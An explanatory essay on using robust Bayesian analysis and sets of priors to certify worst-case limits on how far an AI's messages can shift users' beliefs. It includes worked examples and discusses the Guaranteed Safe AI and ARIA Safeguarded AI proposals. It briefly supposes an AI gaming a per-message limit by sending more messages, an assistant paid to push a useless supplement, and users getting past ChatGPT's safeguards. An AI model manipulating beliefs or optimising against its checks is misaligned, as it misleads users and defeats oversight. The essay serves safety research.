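# Robust Bayesian analysis and sets of priors for worst-case guarantees on AI influence

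## What a guarantee about AI influence on beliefs would state

Robust Bayesian analysis is a branch of statistics for measuring how much a conclusion depends on the opinion someone started with. Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a single prior, the probabilities a person holds before seeing some evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities they hold afterwards. A robust analysis starts with a set of priors, updates each on the same evidence, and reports the range of posteriors. Statisticians use it when nobody can defend one exact prior.

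Chatbots answer questions about medicine, money and politics for enormous numbers of people, and whoever checks such a system before release cannot know what each of them believed beforehand. This makes it hard to limit the system's influence on their beliefs. A guarantee about the typical user may not protect an unusual one. A robust guarantee would cover everyone in a stated set, including the person whose beliefs the system's messages change most.

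Nobody appears to have certified a deployed AI in this way. The guarantee below combines existing ideas from statistics, privacy theory and the economics of persuasion, and is not a published standard.

### One message, one update

An AI sends messages to a receiver, a person whose beliefs may change as a result, and a verifier has to certify a limit on that change. The verifier can see the AI's messaging policy but not the receiver's prior. The policy gives the probability of each message in each possible state of the world, and economists call it a signal or an experiment.

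Suppose the receiver asks a health assistant whether a herbal supplement prevents migraines, and let H be the hypothesis that it does. The assistant replies either "try it" or "don't bother". It replies "try it" with probability 0.6 if the supplement works and 0.2 if it doesn't. It might recommend a useless supplement because the research is noisy or because the manufacturer pays for the assistant, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

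Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after a message m:

P(H | m) = P(m | H) × P(H) / P(m)

Write the same equation for "not H", divide the first by the second, and the awkward term P(m) cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

P(H | m) / P(not H | m) = [P(m | H) / P(m | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The term in the first square bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the message is if H is true than if H is false. So the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For the message "try it", the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

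A receiver who gives the supplement a 0.2 chance of working has prior odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives posterior odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43. One recommendation has more than doubled the receiver's confidence, though they still think the supplement probably doesn't work.

The other reply, "don't bother", has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which lowers the same receiver's belief from 0.2 to 0.11. The receiver assigns probability 0.28 to hearing "try it" and 0.72 to hearing "don't bother", and averaging the two posteriors with those weights gives exactly 0.2 again. Under any policy, a receiver who updates correctly expects no change in belief on average. A limit on the average change, with rises and falls cancelling out, would therefore allow every policy, so the guarantee has to limit how much each single message can change the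 receiver's belief.

### The formula and its quantifiers

Write Γ (gamma) for the set of priors that the verifier treats as possible, π for any one prior in it, and δ (delta) for the largest change the verifier will tolerate. The guarantee is then:

for every prior π in Γ, and for every message m the AI can send under its policy,
|π(H | m) − π(H)| ≤ δ

The verifier fixes δ first, and that one number has to hold for every receiver. If each receiver could have their own δ, the formula would be true of any AI, since no probability can change by more than 1.

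"Every message" is also stricter than it looks. A reply that the assistant gives once in a million conversations counts exactly as much as one it gives all day. (There is one technical exception. Bayes' rule has no answer when a prior gives a message zero probability, so the verifier skips those pairs.)

The next section deals with how to build Γ. For now, let it hold just three priors and apply the migraine policy to each.

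| Prior | After "try it" | Change | After "don't bother" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | +0.23 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | +0.27 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

With δ at 0.25 the certificate fails, even though five of the six changes are within the limit. The smallest limit the verifier could certify is about 0.27. The verifier has to find the largest change in the table, and the only real difficulty is that a realistic Γ contains infinitely many priors, so it has to be found mathematically rather than by checking every row.

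### Shift, level and odds

The formula above is a shift bound, which limits the difference between posterior and prior. A natural alternative is a level bound, which limits the posterior itself, for instance "no receiver ends above 90% confidence in the falsehood". Another is an odds bound, which limits the factor by which a message multiplies the odds of a hypothesis to between 1/k and k, for some number k.

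The same message can satisfy one of these bounds and break another. Suppose the supplement is useless and the verifier is considering three bounds: a shift of at most 0.1, a level of at most 0.9, and an odds factor of at most 4. The assistant replies "try it". The sceptic from before goes from 0.2 to 0.43. That shift of 0.23 breaks the shift bound, but 0.43 is well below the level bound. For someone who was already fairly sure, at 0.85, the odds go from 5.67 to 17 and the probability rises to 0.944. That shift of 0.094 is within the shift bound, but this person is now more than 90% confident in something false, which breaks the level bound. The odds factor is 3 for both people, so the odds bound holds in both cases.

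A message can also violate the odds bound while satisfying the shift and level bounds. Suppose the hypothesis is that somebody has poisoned the town's water, the receiver's prior is one in a thousand, and a message arrives with a likelihood ratio of 50. The posterior is just under 0.05, which is a small change by the shift and level bounds, but the message exceeds the limit set by the odds bound more than ten times over. Here the odds bound seems closer to common sense, because plenty of people would stop drinking the water at one chance in twenty.

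The choice of bound therefore depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. A level bound suits cases where people act once their confidence passes a threshold, but a receiver who was at 0.95 before the conversation breaks a 90% limit even if the AI tells them nothing. The verifier must then either exclude such priors from Γ or blame the AI for a belief it did not cause. Shift and odds bounds avoid this problem because they compare the receiver with their own starting point, but they limit movement towards the truth as strictly as movement away from it. The odds bound also suits a verifier who cannot see priors, because for a receiver who updates correctly, the factor by which the odds change is the likelihood ratio, which is determined by the AI's policy.

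### Why anyone would want the certificate

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for guarantees of this general kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate an AI system's safety quantitatively, to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They objected that present practice relies on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

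*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, calls for a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. An evaluation, by contrast, samples a model's answers to a finite list of prompts. The receiver's existing beliefs are a starting condition in this sense, though the document does not treat them as one.

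Dalrymple et al. define guaranteed safe AI as having three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier, which is an algorithm, produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. Applying this framework to beliefs is new but requires only small changes. The world model becomes Bayes' rule together with Γ, the specification becomes the limit δ, and the verifier's task becomes searching for the largest change in belief. The closest of the paper's eight worked examples is a medical diagnosis agent, whose specification covers accurate diagnosis and effective treatment but not what the patient comes to believe.

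One reason the framework is a good fit is its treatment of uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, for which nobody can defend any single probability. Their formal definition therefore lets a world model return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and a footnote mentions credal sets, which are, strictly, closed and convex sets of distributions. Γ is likewise a set of distributions, used to represent a person's opinions.

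The other is their proposal for handling human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, partly because a model that good would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their world model therefore lists a set of possible behaviours for each human instead of predicting one, and the verifier must check the specification against every behaviour in the set. Replacing "behaviours" with "priors" gives the formula above.

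There is a further reason to bound beliefs in particular, which is that the more obvious target is so hard to write down. The paper takes the case of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on all sorts of facts about the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then somebody has to extract beliefs from a black box, and in any case people disagree about what counts as harm at the edges. A shift or odds bound avoids all of this. The verifier can compute it without knowing whether the supplement works. (A level bound on a falsehood does not have this advantage, since the verifier must first know which claim is false.)

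The drawback is that belief change is only a proxy for harm, and not always a good one. A warning that the building is on fire ought to raise someone's probability of a fire from 0.01 to 0.99, but any tight δ would rule the warning out. Dalrymple and colleagues are also wary of proxies. A measure can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an AI under a limit of 0.1 per message can send more messages, so a verifier who cares about the whole conversation has to apply the limit to the whole conversation.

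The paper also addresses the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough for this approach. Its response is partly that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every safety strategy depends on some beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but the certificate is still only as reliable as the model behind it, and small chances of error compound over many steps. If there is at most a 1% chance at each step that the model is wrong, then by the paper's formula a proof covering 100 steps carries over to the real world with a probability of at least 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

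### What the UK programme works on now

The programme that Dalrymple founded, also called Safeguarded AI, is part of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and has £59m in funding. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check another AI's behaviour against a world model and a specification before letting it act. One specification in the founding document limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A shift bound has much the same form, but its baseline is the prior instead of what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

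The programme has changed course since that document. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the capabilities the machine-learning strand was meant to develop would arrive by default. ARIA dropped the strand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann gives a second reason for the new direction, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

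The programme is now building an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce software and mathematical models with machine-checkable proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22m and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

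Ammann's list of application areas, which runs from cryptographic libraries to vaccine supply chains, does not include persuasion, but the mathematics is more relevant. Ammann still wants a single framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and names "imprecise probabilistic models" among the research areas the programme is meant to advance. Imprecise probability is the study of sets of probability distributions, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists it among the theory teams' areas of expertise. If those teams succeed, a verifier of belief change could probably draw heavily on their work.

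### Four assumptions

The guarantee is a theorem about a model receiver. For it to hold of a real one, four things have to be true.

1. The verifier knows the messaging policy. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 went into the migraine example as plain facts, and every later number came from them.
2. Γ contains the receiver's real prior. The formula promises nothing to a person whose prior lies outside the set.
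3. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule.
4. The receiver reads the source correctly, which means that the likelihood ratio in their head is the one the policy really has. This is separate from the third assumption, because someone who mistakes a paid recommendation for a neutral one can do the arithmetic perfectly and still arrive at the wrong posterior.

The verifier has the most direct control over the second, because the verifier chooses Γ. Adding priors makes it more likely that Γ contains the real prior, but it can also raise the largest change the verifier has to allow for, and never lowers it.

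## Sets of priors and how to compute the range of posteriors

Suppose the verifier of the migraine assistant decides that Γ should contain every prior from 0.2 to 0.4. That interval could describe one receiver whose exact prior the verifier doesn't know, or a million receivers who each have their own exact prior. It could also describe a receiver who has no exact prior and couldn't give a more precise answer than "somewhere between 20% and 40%". The certificate applies without changes to the first two cases, but not always to the third.

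### Whose priors are in the set

The guarantee applies to each prior in Γ separately, so it covers both a single receiver with an unknown prior and a population of receivers with different priors. The population is the more natural interpretation for a deployed AI. Each prior in Γ is then one that some user might hold, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how many users hold it. A verifier who knows that only one user in ten thousand starts with a prior of 0.4 must still protect that user in full.

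The average of everyone's priors can be an opinion that nobody holds, which is a drawback of certifying the result for the average alone, although doing so would be simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two people and two claims, X and Y. One person gives each claim a probability of 1/3, the other gives each 2/3, and both consider the claims independent. Averaging their opinions gives each claim a probability of 1/2 but gives both being true a probability of 5/18, instead of the 1/4 expected if they were independent. Learning Y would therefore raise the average receiver's belief in X from 1/2 to 5/9, although neither real person's belief in X would change.

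A receiver whose own belief is imprecise is harder to handle. The philosopher Mahtani describes someone whose credence in a claim is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.4. The change in such a person's belief isn't a single number, and there is no agreed rule for updating the range. *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) compares three rules. The standard one updates every prior in the range by Bayes' rule and keeps all the results. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (2009) supports this "generalised Bayesian" rule by showing that, of the three rules it examines, only this one treats the good and bad outcomes of a bet symmetrically.

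The certificate still works if the receiver updates every prior in the range, because if no prior moves by more than δ, neither end of the range can move by more than δ. But it can fail if the receiver keeps only the prior that made the message most probable. For example, someone with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 who hears "try it" keeps only 0.4 and updates it to 0.67. The bottom of their range rises by 0.47, although no single prior in the range moves by more than 0.27. The certificate therefore holds only for receivers who have exact priors or update every prior they have.

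People have disagreed about what the sets mean since they first used them. The statistician I. J. Good was an early advocate. On the usual reading of his 1962 "black box" model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes, a person's mind contains an exact probability function, but the person can only get rough comparisons from it, such as "X is more likely than Y". The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this missed the interesting case, in which someone knows their own mind perfectly well but declines to name a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one. Levi required the set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, because he saw those averages as possible ways of settling a conflict between two opinions.

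James Berger revived the idea for statisticians in 1984. He assumed that an exact ideal prior exists even when nobody can specify it, an assumption called the "dogma of ideal precision". Peter Walley attacked this assumption in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which did much to establish the field. He objected that someone who has settled on upper probabilities has no good reason to single out any one prior beneath them as the true one, as Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*.

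This objection seems weaker against a certificate than it is in statistics. A statistician choosing a prior is describing their own uncertainty, and may reasonably doubt that any exact number is right. A verifier is describing somebody else's opinion, which may well be exact even though the verifier can't see it. (The objection comes back for questions that a receiver has never thought about.)

The disagreement also affects which priors belong in the set. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) describes this as a choice between a class of reasonable priors and a reasonable class of priors. Berger's approach requires every prior to be reasonable on its own, whereas in Walley's only the extremes of the whole class matter. A verifier should follow Berger, because each prior in Γ represents a person to protect, and including a prior that nobody could hold may raise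 the certified limit without benefiting anyone.

### Four ways to draw the set

If the only states of the world are "works" and "doesn't work", a credal set is just an interval for P(H), and the classes below are different ways of setting its endpoints. With more states, for instance if the supplement can be useless, mildly helpful or very helpful, the classes can produce sets of different shapes.

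The most direct class is a set of **probability intervals**, with a lower and an upper limit for each state. It assumes that the verifier can defend every limit, and it omits receivers' beliefs about how the states compare. For example, intervals for the separate states may not capture that every receiver thinks a mild effect is at least as likely as a strong one. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) points out that a credal set always determines upper and lower probabilities, but different credal sets can determine the same ones.

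An **ε-contamination class** starts from one prior and allows for error in it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write each member as

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

where π₀ is the base prior, q is the contamination and ε is the amount of error that seems possible. If π₀ gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the lowest prior comes from a q that gives it nothing, which makes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The highest comes from a q that gives it everything, which makes 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. The class takes for granted that π₀ is roughly right for everybody. It's tempting to read ε as the share of users with strange opinions, but that would be a different model. Here every user's prior is at least 90% made up of π₀.

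Verifiers can also restrict q. Berger and Berliner consider contaminations of any kind, symmetric contaminations with a single peak, and contaminations that leave π itself with a single peak. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, sets ε slightly above one half. He wants inferences that will rarely mislead whatever the truth is, and he accepts that they will be weak. He doesn't assume that the priors in so large a set are plausible.

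A **density-ratio class**, which DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced in 1981, puts a floor and a ceiling on the weight of every state:

L(s) ≤ π(s) ≤ U(s)

These weights don't have to add up to 1, so the restriction is on the ratios between them. Let L be a base prior that gives the supplement a 0.2 chance of working, and let U be twice L in every state. The odds can then range from half to twice the base odds, which allows priors from 0.11 to 0.33. Updating is easy because Bayes' rule just multiplies L and U by the likelihood. After a message with a likelihood ratio of 3, the posteriors range from 0.27 to 0.60. Using this class means assuming that nobody's odds differ wildly from the base odds, and Pericchi warns that L and U can be very hard to assess.

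The choice between contamination and density ratios matters most for unlikely hypotheses. In the poisoned water supply example, the prior is one in a thousand and the message has a likelihood ratio of 50, so the base posterior is just under 0.05. With the density-ratio class (U again twice L), the largest posterior is 0.09. With 10% contamination it is 0.85, because the contamination can raise the prior from 0.001 to about 0.1. A verifier who thinks that some receivers already suspect poisoning will want to use contamination, but otherwise the certificate allows for priors that no receiver holds.

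**Quantile and moment constraints** are closer to what a survey can measure. A quantile class limits the probability of regions, for instance by requiring a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 that the supplement prevents at least one migraine a month. A moment class limits an average, such as the number of migraines a receiver expects it to prevent. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) covers both by requiring that the prior average of each chosen function Φₖ not exceed a constant cₖ. For a quantile, Φₖ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it.

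The weakness of these constraints is that they allow too many priors. A receiver could put a probability of 0.3 on exactly 1.37 migraines a month and 0.7 on none, and still satisfy the quantile constraint. Pericchi says that quantile classes allow "very wild priors" unless the verifier also restricts their shape, and shape restrictions make the calculation harder. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) attribute some very wide posterior ranges to the worst prior being able to depend on the data. A later section discusses this dependence.

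### Finding the extreme posteriors

The basic method is to update every prior in the set and take the smallest and largest posteriors. For the migraine interval, updating the two endpoints is enough, because with a fixed likelihood ratio a higher prior always gives a higher posterior. The message "try it" has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the lower prior from 0.2 to 0.43 and the upper prior from 0.4 to 0.67.

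With more states there is no single line of priors to run along, but the ends still matter most. Take two priors, π₁ and π₂, and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. The posterior of the mixture is

P(H | m) = w × P₁(H | m) + (1 − w) × P₂(H | m)

where w = λP₁(m) / [λP₁(m) + (1 − λ)P₂(m)]. Since w is between 0 and 1, the mixture's posterior lies between the other two. A mixture can therefore never produce a posterior more extreme than both of its ingredients. If Γ is a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, then every prior in it is a mixture of the corners and the verifier only has to update those.

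For example, suppose the assistant replies "try it" with probability 0.2 if the supplement is useless, 0.5 if it helps mildly and 0.9 if it helps strongly. The earlier figure of 0.6 for a supplement that works is now an average, correct only for a receiver who thinks a mild effect is three times as likely as a strong one. Let Γ be the set of all priors that assign "works" a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 and a strong effect a probability of at most 0.1. This set has four corners.

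| Useless | Mild | Strong | Prior for "works" | Posterior after "try it" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The posteriors range from 0.38 to 0.67. Two receivers who both start at 0.2 can reach different posteriors because they disagree about how strongly a working supplement would help. Without the limit on strong effects, a receiver could assign the whole 0.4 to "strong" and reach 0.75.

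Listing corners becomes impractical when there are many states. Cozman's alternative is to treat the problem as a linear-fractional programme, which means maximising one linear function divided by another, subject to linear constraints. Write ℓ(s) for the probability of the message in state s. The verifier looks for the prior in Γ that maximises

[sum of ℓ(s)π(s) over the states where H is true] / [sum of ℓ(s)π(s) over all states]

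On a finite list of states, all four classes above (with unrestricted contaminations) are defined by linear constraints on π, so the same method works for each. The posterior probability of H is a ratio, but a change of variables removes the division. Let D be the denominator, y(s) = π(s)/D and t = 1/D. The upper bound is the maximum of the sum of ℓ(s)y(s) over the states where H is true, provided that the sum of ℓ(s)y(s) over all states is 1, the y(s) sum to t, and y satisfies every limit on π multiplied by t. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly.

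Cozman also describes a method due to Michael Lavine that suits level bounds particularly well. To find out whether any posterior exceeds 0.9, the verifier doesn't need to know the largest posterior. It's enough to maximise

P(H and m) − 0.9 × P(m)

over Γ, and check whether the answer is above zero. If it isn't, no receiver in the set ends above 90% confidence. Repeating the test with other thresholds closes in on the largest posterior itself.

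Bounding the shift takes more care, because the prior that gives the largest posterior may not give the largest shift. Suppose a population consists of two camps with priors of 0.1 and 0.9, and a message arrives with a likelihood ratio of 9. The first camp moves to 0.5, a shift of 0.4, and the second moves to 0.99, a shift of 0.09. But a receiver with a prior of 0.25 would move to 0.75, a shift of 0.5, so a verifier who checks only the ends of the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 would certify a limit that is too small for the whole interval. If nobody falls between the two camps, however, filling the gap to make the set convex raises the bound unnecessarily from 0.4 to 0.5. Levi's argument for convexity was about compromises within one mind, so it doesn't justify assuming that a divided population includes people with intermediate priors.

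The robust Bayesian literature is mostly about ranges of posteriors, but its tools are easy to adapt to shifts from prior to posterior. The verifier can divide the priors for H into slices, from 0.20 to 0.21, from 0.21 to 0.22 and so on, and solve a linear programme for the largest posterior in each slice. Subtracting the slice's lower edge from that posterior gives an upper bound on the upward shift in that slice. The largest of these bounds is never below the true maximum shift and exceeds it by at most 0.01, the width of a slice. For downward shifts, the verifier finds the smallest posterior in each slice and subtracts it from the slice's upper edge.

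Computing the range of posteriors is still hard when there are many variables. Cozman works with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables that each have their own probabilities. If 20 of those variables have credal sets with two corners each, one exact method of combining them needs 2²⁰ updates, or about a million. Faster methods increase the posterior step by step, but they can stop at a local maximum. That might be good enough for an analyst exploring a model, but a verifier who misses the worst prior will issue a false certificate. Cozman sketches a way to combine Lavine's method with a global optimiser that is guaranteed to converge, though the approach still needed testing in practice.

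### Huber's formulas for a contaminated prior

For ε-contamination with no restriction on q, the verifier doesn't need a programme at all. Peter Huber worked out the extremes in 1973, and Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, restate them. Let P₀(H | m) be the posterior from the base prior, and let ε* = ε/(1 − ε). Then:

largest posterior = [P₀(H | m) + ε*r(H)] / [1 + ε*r(H)]

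smallest posterior = P₀(H | m) / [1 + ε*r(not H)]

Here r(H) is the highest probability of the message in any state where H is true, divided by the message's overall probability under the base prior, and r(not H) is the same ratio for states where H is false. The formulas take this form because the worst contamination puts all its weight on one state. Belief in H is highest when q puts all its weight on the state where H is true and the message is most probable, and lowest when q puts it all on the state where H is false and the message is most probable.

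For example, suppose a more accurate assistant replies "try it" with probability 0.9 if a supplement works and 0.1 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The base prior is 0.1 and ε is 0.1.

1. The base prior has odds of 1/9, which the message multiplies to 1, so P₀(H | m) = 0.5.
2. The overall probability of "try it" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
3. So r(H) = 0.9/0.18 = 5 and r(not H) = 0.1/0.18 = 0.556, and ε* = 0.1/0.9 = 0.111.
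4. The largest posterior is (0.5 + 0.556)/1.556 = 0.68.
5. The smallest posterior is 0.5/1.062 = 0.47.

Updating the two ends of the prior interval, 0.09 and 0.19, gives the same answer. Most of the shift comes from the message rather than from uncertainty about the prior. A receiver at 0.19 shifts by 0.49, but one at the base prior still shifts by 0.40.

The range tends to widen when the base prior made the message unlikely, because the message's overall probability is in the denominator of r. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) gives an example using single-peaked priors with 10% contamination. The base prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 2, and the observation has a variance of 1. When the observation is 1, the interval with a 95% posterior probability under the base prior has a posterior probability between 94.5% and 95.1% across the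 class. When the observation is 3, which is less likely under the base prior, the range is 86.1% to 96.3%. A verifier should therefore expect the AI's most surprising messages to be among the hardest to certify.

Restricting the contaminations can narrow the range of posteriors a lot. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test, and the question is whether the child's true score is above 100. With 10% contamination, single-peaked priors and a median fixed at 100, the posterior probability is between 0.89 and 0.91. Huber's formulas, which allow any contamination, give 0.82 to 0.92 for the same test. Most of the extra width is at the lower end and comes from priors with a spike of probability at exactly 100, which hardly anybody would hold.

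### The Wasserman–Kadane theorem

Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, found a bound that covers many classes at once and needs only the upper and lower probabilities of the set. For a message m, it is

largest posterior ≤ a / (a + b)

where a is the upper Choquet integral of the likelihood over the states where H is true, and b is the lower Choquet integral over the states where H is false. A Choquet integral is a way of averaging when there are only upper or lower probabilities to average with. It cuts the likelihood into horizontal layers and weights each layer by the upper (or lower) probability of the states that reach it.

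In the three-state supplement example, "mild" and "strong" both have a likelihood of at least 0.5, and their combined upper probability is 0.4, so the bottom layer contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Only "strong" has a higher likelihood, 0.9, and its upper probability is 0.1, so the top layer contributes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Adding the layers gives a = 0.24. "Useless" has a likelihood of 0.2 and a lower probability of 0.6, so b = 0.12. The upper bound is a/(a + b) = 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67, which matches the largest posterior in the table of corners. The verifier finds the smallest posterior of H by subtracting the largest posterior of "not H" from 1.

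In general the result is only an upper bound, because the prior that makes a as large as possible may not be the one that makes b as small as possible. Wasserman and Kadane proved that, for sets satisfying two technical conditions, the bound is exact if and only if the upper probability is 2-alternating, which means that for any two events A and B

upper(A or B) ≤ upper(A) + upper(B) − upper(A and B)

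Unrestricted ε-contamination classes meet this requirement. When a set doesn't, the verifier can still use the bound, because an inexact bound is too high rather than too low. The certificate will then be more conservative than necessary but still true.

Caprio and colleagues extended the theorem to sets of likelihoods, which matter when receivers misjudge the source. They also proved that a 2-alternating upper probability remains 2-alternating after an update, so the verifier can apply the theorem again to the next message in a conversation.

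### Credal sets in AI regulation

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes using credal sets to certify AI systems, though not for their effect on beliefs. It considers a regulator who can test a company's model but can't see inside it. The company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the company's price based on how its model does in the tests. The regulator wants a menu on which companies with non-compliant models expect to lose money and stay out, while companies with compliant models expect a profit and enter.

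Their main theorem is that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set. The set must be convex because a company with two bad models can switch between them at random. In one experiment, the regulator prohibited three distributions over three outcomes, and a company mixed them in equal parts. A regulator who compared the results with each prohibited distribution separately gave the company a licence, but one who tested against the whole credal set did not.

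This is a problem for regulators who use a checklist, because a model that fails any one requirement is non-compliant. The non-compliant set is therefore a union of several sets, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. The proposed workaround is to also prohibit every mixture of non-compliant models. This excludes all the non-compliant models, but it also excludes some companies whose models comply.

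Singh and colleagues' set contains the distributions of test results that the regulator prohibits, whereas Γ contains the priors of the receivers the verifier has to protect. A regulator could still try to license assistants by testing how they influence beliefs about supplements whose effects are already known. The paper doesn't consider this case, but its theorem suggests that such licensing would work poorly.

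The assistant that recommends a supplement with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't can change the odds by a factor of 9, and so can a perverse one that does the reverse. Both break an odds limit of 4. If a company tosses a fair coin before each conversation to decide which assistant answers, the probability of "try it" is 0.5 whether or not the supplement works, so a receiver who knows about the coin but can't see how it landed learns nothing from the answer. This mixture of two prohibited assistants satisfies any odds limit, so the prohibited set isn't convex and no menu of licences can enforce the limit perfectly. If the regulator prohibited all mixtures too, it would ban an assistant that has no influence on such a receiver's beliefs.

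## Bounds that hold whatever the receiver's prior

The odds limit in the licensing example didn't depend on a set of priors, because the AI's policy alone determines the likelihood ratio. A cap on that ratio also limits the shift in probability, so a verifier can certify a bound on that shift for every prior without choosing Γ.

### From the likelihood ratio to the shift

Suppose that every message has a likelihood ratio between 1/L and L, for some number L above 1. A message with a ratio of exactly L raises belief the most. It takes a receiver from a prior p to a posterior of Lp/(1 − p + Lp), so

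shift = (L − 1)p(1 − p) / (1 − p + Lp)

Dividing the top and bottom by p(1 − p) gives

shift = (L − 1) / [1/p + L/(1 − p)]

Only the denominator now depends on p, and the shift is largest where the denominator is smallest. Its derivative is −1/p² + L/(1 − p)², which is zero when (1 − p)/p = √L. The worst prior is therefore p = 1/(1 + √L). At that prior the denominator is (1 + √L)², and because L − 1 = (√L − 1)(√L + 1),

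largest shift = (√L − 1) / (√L + 1)

The receiver whose probability changes most starts with odds of 1/√L and ends with odds of √L, so their final probability that the claim is true equals their initial probability that it was false. A message with a likelihood ratio of 1/L can lower a receiver's probability by the same amount, by moving their odds from √L to 1/√L.

The original migraine assistant has an L of 3 and a largest shift of 0.27, from 0.37 to 0.63. The earlier set of priors from 0.2 to 0.4 contains 0.37, so establishing that set would not give a verifier a smaller bound. The more accurate assistant has an L of 9 and a largest shift of 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75. Knowing the prior helps much more when it is far from the worst one. The message about the poisoned water supply, with a ratio of 50, could shift somebody by 0.75, but it shifts a receiver who starts at one in a thousand by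 less than 0.05.

A verifier who starts from a tolerable shift δ can solve the formula for L:

L ≤ [(1 + δ)/(1 − δ)]²

The last column of this table applies to an assistant that gives one of two answers and is right equally often whichever is true.

| Largest shift allowed (δ) | Largest likelihood ratio (L) | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.10 | 1.49 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 74% |
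| 0.50 | 9 | 90% |

A small δ clearly rules out a lot of useful information, and a later section covers this loss. Level bounds, such as a 90% cap on the receiver's belief, have no equivalent guarantee. However close L is to 1, someone with a prior just under 90% will end up above 90%.

### Hypotheses that cover many states

The derivation treated "the supplement works" as a single state. If a hypothesis covers several states, the probability of a message given the hypothesis is an average over those states, weighted by the receiver's prior. Receivers with different priors can therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio. In the three-state example, the ratio for "try it" is 3 for a receiver who thinks a mild effect is three times as likely as a strong one, but 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for a receiver who thinks any effect would be strong.

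An average lies between its smallest and largest members, so no prior can push the ratio beyond that of the most extreme pair of states. A bound on one hypothesis requires the cap to hold between every state where the hypothesis is true and every state where it is false. A certificate that covers any hypothesis a receiver might form about the states requires the cap to hold between every pair of states.

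The other reply, "don't bother," gives the most extreme pair. The assistant says it with probability 0.8 if the supplement is useless and 0.1 if it helps strongly, so L is 8 and the largest shift is 0.48. A verifier who lumped the mild and strong effects together would have certified a bound of 0.27, even though the reply could move a receiver from 74% sure of a strong effect to 26%.

### The same bound in privacy theory

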